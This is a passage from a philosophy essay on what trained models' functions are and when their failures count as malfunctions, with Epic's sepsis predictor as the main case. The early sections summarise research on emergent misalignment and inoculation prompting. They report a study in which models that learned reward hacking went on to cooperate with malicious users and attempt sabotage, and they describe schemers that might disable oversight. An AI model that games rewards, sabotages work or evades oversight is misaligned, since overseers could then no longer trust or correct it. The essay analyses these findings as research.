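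Tan and colleagues (2025) applied inoculation prompting to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Their training examples contained insecure code. Training prompts that mentioned malice almost completely prevented the wider misbehaviour, while prompts that mentioned being evil worked somewhat less well. The effect also depends on what the model already associates with the words in the prompt. After teaching a model to expect that Bob speaks Spanish, Tan and colleagues could use "You are Bob." as an inoculation prompt.

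The loss may explain this. Suppose a model gives a cheating program a probability of 1% after an ordinary request and 50% after a request to cheat (the figures are invented). The loss is about 4.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. When the request is to cheat, training therefore has much less error to correct and puts less pressure on the weights to make the model cheat whatever the request. Similarly, in the model with two paths, the strong path removed most of the error that would have made the weak one grow.

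If this explanation is right, a prompt that elicits the unwanted behaviour more strongly should also inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues expected this and recommend choosing prompts this way, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites their finding that elicitation strength and inoculation are correlated. But the recommendation can be hard to follow. In the experiments in *Inoculation Adapters*, the prompts often failed to elicit the bad behaviour, possibly because the model rejected harmful requests before fine-tuning. The most effective of ten rewordings told the model to play a wicked adviser.

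Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking extended the idea to reinforcement learning. Researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments from the company's production training, where the cheats earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

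The same rewarded outputs can leave a model with different dispositions, depending on what it was asked to do when it produced them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains inoculation as changing which association the model learns between prompts and behaviour. A selected-effects theorist can welcome this explanation, because cheating that lowered the loss by complying with a request was selected for something different from cheating that lowered the loss without such a request. A record of only outputs and scores would not show this difference.

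Adding the prompts to the record still leaves some indeterminacy. An inoculated model might have learned to do as it is told, or to cheat only when certain words appear. Tan and colleagues were surprised to find that telling an inoculated model that it writes *secure* code could still bring out the general misbehaviour, which neither description predicts.

### Which motives training would favour

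Late in 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which is meant to predict what will motivate an AI system from the way training selects behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, restates it. The model's unit is the cognitive pattern, which is roughly anything inside a system that drives its choices. A pattern's actions in training can help it keep influencing the system after deployment. The hypothesis is that the more a pattern's actions do this, the more likely the pattern is to control the system's behaviour later.

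The follow-up lists three kinds of pattern that would do well by this standard:

- fitness-seekers, which want reward or influence in deployment for its own sake;
- schemers, which want that influence because it would give them power to pursue some long-term goal;
- kludges, which are collections of narrower motives that happen to earn reward in training, such as flattering users or writing the expected test results into a program.

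If one way of behaving earns the most reward, all three will behave that way during training, but they would probably behave differently afterwards. A schemer might try to disable oversight, whereas a kludge is unlikely to be good at strategies unlike anything in its training.

One can infer a good deal about a model's behaviour in training from the reward alone, and rule out motives that would have led to worse scores. If cheating raised the score and the system could find ways to cheat, a strong aversion to cheating is unlikely to have survived unchanged. But the reward doesn't distinguish a schemer from a kludge that scores equally well, just as it doesn't distinguish the weights (0.3, 0.7) from (0.7, 0.3). Which one training produces depends on other factors, such as the starting weights or how easily training can produce each pattern.

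Sober's distinction also applies to schemers. A schemer earns reward because it wants influence, so training selects for wanting influence. Its long-term goal could be almost anything without affecting its score. If a schemer emerged from training with a particular goal, there would have been selection *of* that goal but not selection *for* it. The goal would have no evolutionary function, even though it might be the most important thing about the system to the people dealing with it.

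The behavioural selection model is also more hypothetical than a theory of functions, because it concerns which motives training would favour if they arose. A motive has a selected-effects function only if it did arise and its effects helped to keep it. A pure desire for reward might do extremely well in training, but if no model has ever had one, it has no function.

The follow-up concedes that the model leaves out some important influences, and that one of these, a system's reflection on its own motives, might be the dominant one. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than selection among our distant ancestors, and the follow-up predicts that something similar will be true of AI systems once they can remember more and communicate better with one another. If so, even a perfect account of what training favoured would be out of date after a period of use.

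*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* concludes that researchers need evidence that can separate rival hypotheses about a model's underlying motives, because training could improve the model's results on alignment tests without changing those motives. The permeable wall in CoinRun provided such evidence because the two hypotheses predicted different behaviour there, unlike in training.

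### How much the indeterminacy matters

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, also by Artiga, defines the problem as a theory allowing several contents in a case where science and common sense support only one. The two-cue model doesn't raise this problem for the evolutionary view, because neither science nor common sense gives us any reason to think that training selected for shape rather than colour, or the reverse. A theory that implied either one would go beyond the facts.

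According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett also finds such indeterminacy unproblematic in the frog, and Papineau accepts it for creatures whose minds don't separate beliefs from desires. Artiga warns that if a theory allows indeterminacy in frogs, it will be hard to rule out in more complex organisms, where we do expect a specific answer. The warning applies to large language models too, since their training data contain an enormous number of features that nearly always occur together.

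A coarse function is still much better than none. Training favoured the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right past obstacles to where the coin was. This explains why the agent has the habit and rules out many other descriptions of what the habit is for, such as warming the chip or staying away from walls. A more precise description would not explain the agent's past any better, because the explanation covers only levels where the coin was at the right-hand end.

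Coarse functions are a bigger problem for anyone who hoped that functions would determine what internal states represent. If a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, a state with a coarse function represents something like "the coin, or the end of the level". When the coin is not at the end of the level, there may be no fact about whether the state is mistaken, which also affects whether the agent has malfunctioned. Functions are also a poor guide to behaviour in such cases. The two models in the table have the same evolutionary function, so predicting which will get the new case right requires looking at the weights.

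People's intentions can also leave cases open, though they may look more definite than training data. The designers of CoinRun, for example, wanted the agent to get the coin. But Langosco and colleagues describe the choice of the yellow gem as a failure only if the agent is *meant* to collect lines and not gems. If its designers had never thought about gems or red lines, their intentions would leave that case as open as the training data did.

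Indeterminacy therefore makes evolutionary functions less specific but does not eliminate them, and how specific they are depends on the training data. In the two-cue model, conflicting cues in 2% of the examples are enough to move the second weight towards zero and the first towards 1. Training on those examples gives the model the function of tracking the first cue, which it would not otherwise have.

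## Whether failure in a new setting is a malfunction

Models often do worse in use than they did in their developers' tests. Whether such a model has malfunctioned depends on its function and the conditions in which it is supposed to perform that function. A program that predicts sepsis in hospital patients is a good test case because independent researchers have studied it repeatedly and learned a fair amount about how its developer trained it.

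### A sepsis predictor in new hospitals

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, added a model to the software to recalculate each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

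Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUC, or "area under the curve". If we pick at random one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the first patient the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported values from 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and their colleagues tested the model on close to 40,000 hospitalizations in Michigan, left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, and got 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

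Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their patients and had defined sepsis differently, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. If calibrating means rescaling the scores or moving the alert threshold, it could change the number of alerts but not the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. The objection about definitions is better, because a model can do well under one definition of sepsis and badly under another.

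In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model. The original was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. The new version combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also adopted a current international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which it says didn't exist when it developed the first model (quoted in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review).

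*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. But when the new version's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

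### Normal conditions

Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, describes two ways a thing can fail to perform its function. It may be malformed, like a deaf ear, or it may have nothing wrong with it but lack the background conditions that helped its ancestors perform the function. Millikan calls those conditions Normal, with a capital N to show that the term refers to history rather than to what is common today.

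A moth can get trapped circling a lamp even though nothing in the moth is broken. On one explanation, flying insects keep their backs turned towards the brightest thing around, which at night used to be the sky. This kept their ancestors upright. Near a lamp, the same response tilts the moth again and again, which keeps it circling. Lamps are now common in many places where moths live, but they are not among the moth's Normal conditions.

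Artefacts need suitable conditions too. Millikan points out that a washing machine is designed to stand upright on a fairly level floor, run on about 110 volts, and take clothes with ordinary dirt on them, not wet tar. An engineer could list most of these conditions, but nobody could do the same for the sepsis predictor, because training may have relied on regularities that no one noticed, such as how soon nurses recorded a temperature or how long the laboratory took to report a result.

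Normal conditions are also narrower than the conditions in the training data. Suppose a model's training data included intensive care patients, but it never predicted well for them. Training kept its weights because it predicted well for other patients, so intensive care was not a Normal condition for it. If it later fails in intensive care, it is outside its Normal conditions even though no distribution shift has occurred (the data in use are like the training data).

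### Ways of going wrong

Philosophers of medicine have had a similar argument about disease. Many hold that a disease requires a dysfunction, meaning that some part fails to do its job. Matthewson and Griffiths argue in *Biological Criteria of Disease* (2017) that biology has two sources of norms, which together generate four ways for an organism to go wrong. One is mechanism failure. Veit (2021), in *Biological normativity*, describes their example, a strain of mouse that becomes obese because its receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, are faulty. An ordinary mouse might also become obese in a cage where rich food never ran out, but its receptors could be working perfectly.

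A list of ways a trained model goes wrong can follow the same approach, though the entries below don't match Matthewson and Griffiths's four one to one.

| What went wrong | How it could happen to the sepsis predictor | What would be evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken mechanism | A weight is corrupted, or the hospital's software sends temperatures in the wrong units | A sound copy with correct inputs gives different scores for the same patients |
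| Mismatch | Patients or hospital routines differ from those with which the model succeeded in training | Accuracy recovers on patients like the original ones, or after training on the new ones |
| Wrong target | Training rewarded agreement with clinicians and not early warning | The training labels depend on what clinicians did, and accuracy disappears before they act |
| Ordinary error | A generally good rule misjudges an unusual patient | Errors are no more common than they were in training |

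Ordinary error can't explain a fall in AUC from about 0.8 to 0.63, because the tests that Epic reported already included it. A broken mechanism is also unlikely, because several groups found poor results at different hospitals, and the same damage probably didn't occur at all of them. But a fault at one site is possible. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the original model. A result below 0.5 is a good reason to check whether the data are reaching the model correctly.

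A comparison of nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters, provides better evidence of mismatch. It found that the original model did worse where sepsis was more frequent and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Wong and colleagues' results for the original model also suggest mismatch. Its AUC varied from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems. Differing definitions of sepsis can't explain that variation, because they applied the same definition at all four.

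However, sepsis may be harder to predict in very sick patients, even for a model trained on similar patients. The new version helps to separate these explanations because all four health systems had retrained it on their own patients. If unfamiliar patients were the only problem, retraining should have removed the differences between hospitals. The gap between the best and worst results shrank from 0.19 to 0.10, but the new version still did worse at the two systems that consisted only of large specialist centres. Some of the variation therefore probably comes from the difficulty of predicting sepsis in these patients rather than from a mismatch with the training data. It is unclear how much, because Epic changed the type of model at the same time.

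The evidence for a wrong target comes from how Epic trained the original model. According to Singh, the training data labelled a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

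Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and clinicians order antibiotics for 40 of them and for 60 of the other 950. A model that uses only the presence of an antibiotic order would catch 80% of the sepsis cases and correctly clear 94% of the other patients. Its AUC would be 0.87, counting ties as half. Before any antibiotics were ordered, every patient would have the same score and the AUC would be 0.5.

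University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which the original model's AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. The AUC was 0.62 when the researchers used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only those made before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis.

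The timing alone doesn't prove that the model relied on clinicians' decisions. Patients are often sicker by the time a clinician orders a culture, so their temperature and blood pressure may have become more informative. Researchers could test this by deleting every trace of clinicians' decisions from records made after the order, but keeping the vital signs. If the AUC fell to nearly 0.5, the model had been relying on the clinicians. A logistic regression is also easy to examine, because each input has its own weight. Researchers with access to the training data could retrain the model without antibiotics as an input and measure how much of its reported accuracy remained.

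Even without these experiments, a wrong target is the best explanation for most of the original model's failure to give early warning, and mismatch probably explains some of the variation between hospitals. The training data also help determine the model's function, because sepsis and recognised sepsis did not always coincide, unlike the cues in the two-cue model. When clinicians missed a case and nobody billed for it, the data labelled the patient as free of sepsis, so training penalised the model for scoring that patient highly. On a selected-effects theory, the model's function was to find the cases that clinicians recognised, and it may have done this quite well.

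### Whether software can fall short of its type

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that a copy of a program cannot malfunction in the way a screwdriver can. They distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it is less reliable or effective than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth. It *misfunctions* if it can do its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer.

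We call a starter motor defective because others do better. But copies of a program contain the same instructions, so as long as the hardware works, no copy does better than another. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them. Every copy will add perfectly. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the mistake lies in the design and that no copy has malfunctioned. They allow only that a whole type of software can misfunction, in a loose sense, by comparison with other software for the same job.

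The original sepsis predictor had the same fixed weights everywhere, so on this argument no hospital had a defective copy, and the fault was in Epic's design. Baker would still call the failure a malfunction, because she counts defective design as one source of malfunction. Her example is the Ford Pinto, whose petrol tank could explode in a collision. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "malfunction". Either way, Epic had to change the model, because replacing one hospital's copy with another's would have made no difference.

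A more important question is whether a copy should be judged only against other current copies. Boorse defines normal functioning in an organism as what is statistically typical of its kind. Matthewson and Griffiths object, as Veit reports, that an animal with lice is in a pathological state even if its whole population has had lice for a generation. A selected-effects theory can explain why, because it compares an animal's parts with those of its ancestors. Software has ancestors too, so a spam detector still counts as broken even if fine-tuning has ruined every copy. This comparison doesn't show that the original sepsis predictor malfunctioned, though, because no earlier version had given better warnings.

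Corrupted weights are the clearest exception to Floridi and colleagues' argument. Floridi and colleagues consider a scratched disc that alters one of a program's instructions, and they are inclined to blame such failures on the hardware. That is reasonable when a faulty chip miscalculates while the file itself is intact. But suppose a disk error changes one of a model's weights, and the hospital then copies the altered file to new computers. The new hardware works properly, but the copies still give wrong scores. Nobody designed the altered file, which counts against calling it a new type of software with its own design, as Floridi and colleagues could. Millikan's view that a mispronounced word can keep the function of the word it was copied from, even if nobody understands it, fits this case better. The altered file is likewise a malformed copy, and it malfunctions when the changed weight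 makes it fail.

Such a fault may go unnoticed for a long time. Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, use Jansen's distinction between *having* a malfunction and *being* malfunctioning. A car whose ignition plug is soaked in fuel has a malfunction even while parked in the garage, but it is malfunctioning only when someone tries to start it and fails. If the corrupted weight affects only patients with very low temperatures, the model has a malfunction even before it processes data from such a patient. Jansen also ties each function to a type of situation. No car has the function of driving while chained to a block of concrete, so a chained car that fails to drive isn't malfunctioning. This supports treating mismatch as something other than malfunction.

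The new version of the sepsis predictor raises a further problem for the argument from identical copies, because hospitals retrain it and so its copies differ. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another. If a hospital retrained its version on mislabelled records, that version could be worse than its users had reason to expect. It would then be dysfunctional by Floridi and colleagues' definition, unless each local version counts as a separate type. A lower AUC alone wouldn't show that a version is dysfunctional. The version at the University of Michigan had an AUC of 0.82 and the one at MetroHealth in Cleveland had 0.92, but Michigan's patients had longer stays and more sepsis, so there was no reason to expect the same AUC at both.

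A trained model can therefore malfunction, but most of its failures in new settings are not malfunctions. When a model with intact weights and correct inputs fails, it is usually because people are using it outside its Normal conditions or because training gave it a function they didn't want.

### How far past selection justifies trust

A function that comes from selection implies past success, but that success supports trust in a model only in conditions like those in which it occurred. Some philosophers who use functions to explain how beliefs are justified include a similar restriction. Graham's *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* describes a view on which a belief has warrant, at least provisionally, if it comes from a normally functioning process that has the function of forming true beliefs and is reliable in normal conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia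 of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* explains that Alvin Plantinga, another defender of this approach, also denies that proper function is enough for warrant. These theories are about beliefs, but the restriction to suitable conditions applies equally to medical software.

Often no one can say which similarities matter. A new hospital may have patients of the same ages and with the same illnesses as the original three, but a faster or slower laboratory. For a model that relies on test results, the laboratory's speed may matter more than the patients' ages, and its users might discover this only after the model has failed.

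The large number of patients in the training data can also be misleading. Epic had more than 400,000 encounters, but they came from only three health systems, so anything that was the same for all patients within a system could take at most three values in the data. Suppose one system in ten has a routine that makes the model fail. If Epic had picked its three systems at random, there would be a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of them had the routine. Adding another million patients from the same three systems wouldn't change that. With thirty systems, the chance would fall to about 4%.

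The heart has a much longer history of selection than the sepsis predictor. Over millions of years and in many climates, hearts pumped blood in animals that were cold, starving, pregnant, injured or old. Whether those animals survived and reproduced depended on their hearts actually moving blood. Training tested the sepsis predictor by whether it agreed with hospital records, which is a much less direct test of whether it could help patients.

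Still, a long record of success does not guarantee success in new conditions. The moth's response to light had worked for a very long time, but always without lamps. How much a past record tells us depends on whether past conditions varied in the respects that matter now. A model has one advantage over the moth, because its developers can test it in new conditions before anyone depends on it.

### Three ways to extend the trust

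Developers can train a model on a wider range of conditions. Training on data from more hospitals would make it harder for a sepsis predictor to depend on one laboratory's routine, just as more varied levels helped the CoinRun agents. But developers can only vary what they have thought of or what their data include, and data from different sources may all have the same gap. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts only patients who eventually received both a culture and antibiotics. If clinicians everywhere miss some kind of sepsis and never treat it, a model trained on data from every hospital in the country would still learn that those patients don't have sepsis.

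Another option is to keep selecting while the model is in use, by retraining it on local patients and replacing it when it gets worse. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing clinicians its scores. They detected no decline over about six months. But six months is short, and a STAT analysis found that the original version's predictive value fell significantly over time, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022).

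Continued selection also becomes harder to interpret once clinicians see the scores. An alert may prompt a clinician to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help determine whether the patient counts as having sepsis, so the model can make its own predictions look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived. A hospital that retrained its model on such records could end up selecting partly for the ability to influence clinicians. Hospitals can also be slow to drop a poor model, especially one that comes with their record-keeping software, so a model's continued use is weak evidence that it predicts well.

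Developers can also state a function together with its conditions. Epic does this in one respect by recommending that clinicians ignore the new version's scores during a patient's first hour if a complete blood count isn't available yet, because the scores vary too much. This is much better than giving clinicians a number they shouldn't trust, but someone still needs to check those patients for sepsis. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria within the first hour and before a blood count was available, so the model had no usable score for them.

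Developers can also use stated conditions as an excuse. If they may add a condition after every failure, they can always say that the model works perfectly in the right circumstances. Stated conditions are informative only if developers publish them before the failure and users can check whether they hold. A user can check "patients with a blood count", but not "hospitals similar to those in the training data", unless someone can say what counts as similar.

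### What the hospitals wanted

The original predictor's failure looks simpler on the deployment account. Hospitals used the model to warn clinicians about sepsis early enough to help. A warning that arrives after the clinician has ordered treatment doesn't serve that purpose, whatever training rewarded. The model therefore failed to perform its deployment function in the hospitals Epic had supplied it for, so it is natural to call the failure a malfunction on Baker's definition. On Floridi and colleagues' view, the failure is still a design error because every copy fails in the same way.

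The two theories also have different implications for the weight that the original model gave to antibiotics. On the evolutionary view, the weight was doing what training had kept it for if it identified patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. On the deployment view, it had no function in early warning because it contributed nothing to it. The training history explains how this fault arose. The deployment view identifies what Epic needed to repair, and it matters more to a hospital deciding whether to switch the model off.

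Hospitals use sepsis predictors for different purposes, and a model may serve one better than another. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, American hospitals use SEP-1 to report their quality of care, and public health officials designed a third to track sepsis across the population. The same locally trained model had its highest AUC, 0.94, on SEP-1, although it had not been trained on that definition. Its AUC was 0.89 on Sepsis-3 and 0.85 on the third definition.

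The results are less reassuring for early warning. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC didn't fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which clinicians use to judge how severe sepsis is. The model may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions, or patients with and without sepsis may be harder to tell apart at that stage. A hospital that wants to catch sepsis before its clinicians do should judge the model by the AUC of 0.75, even though the model does much better on the definition used for quality reports.
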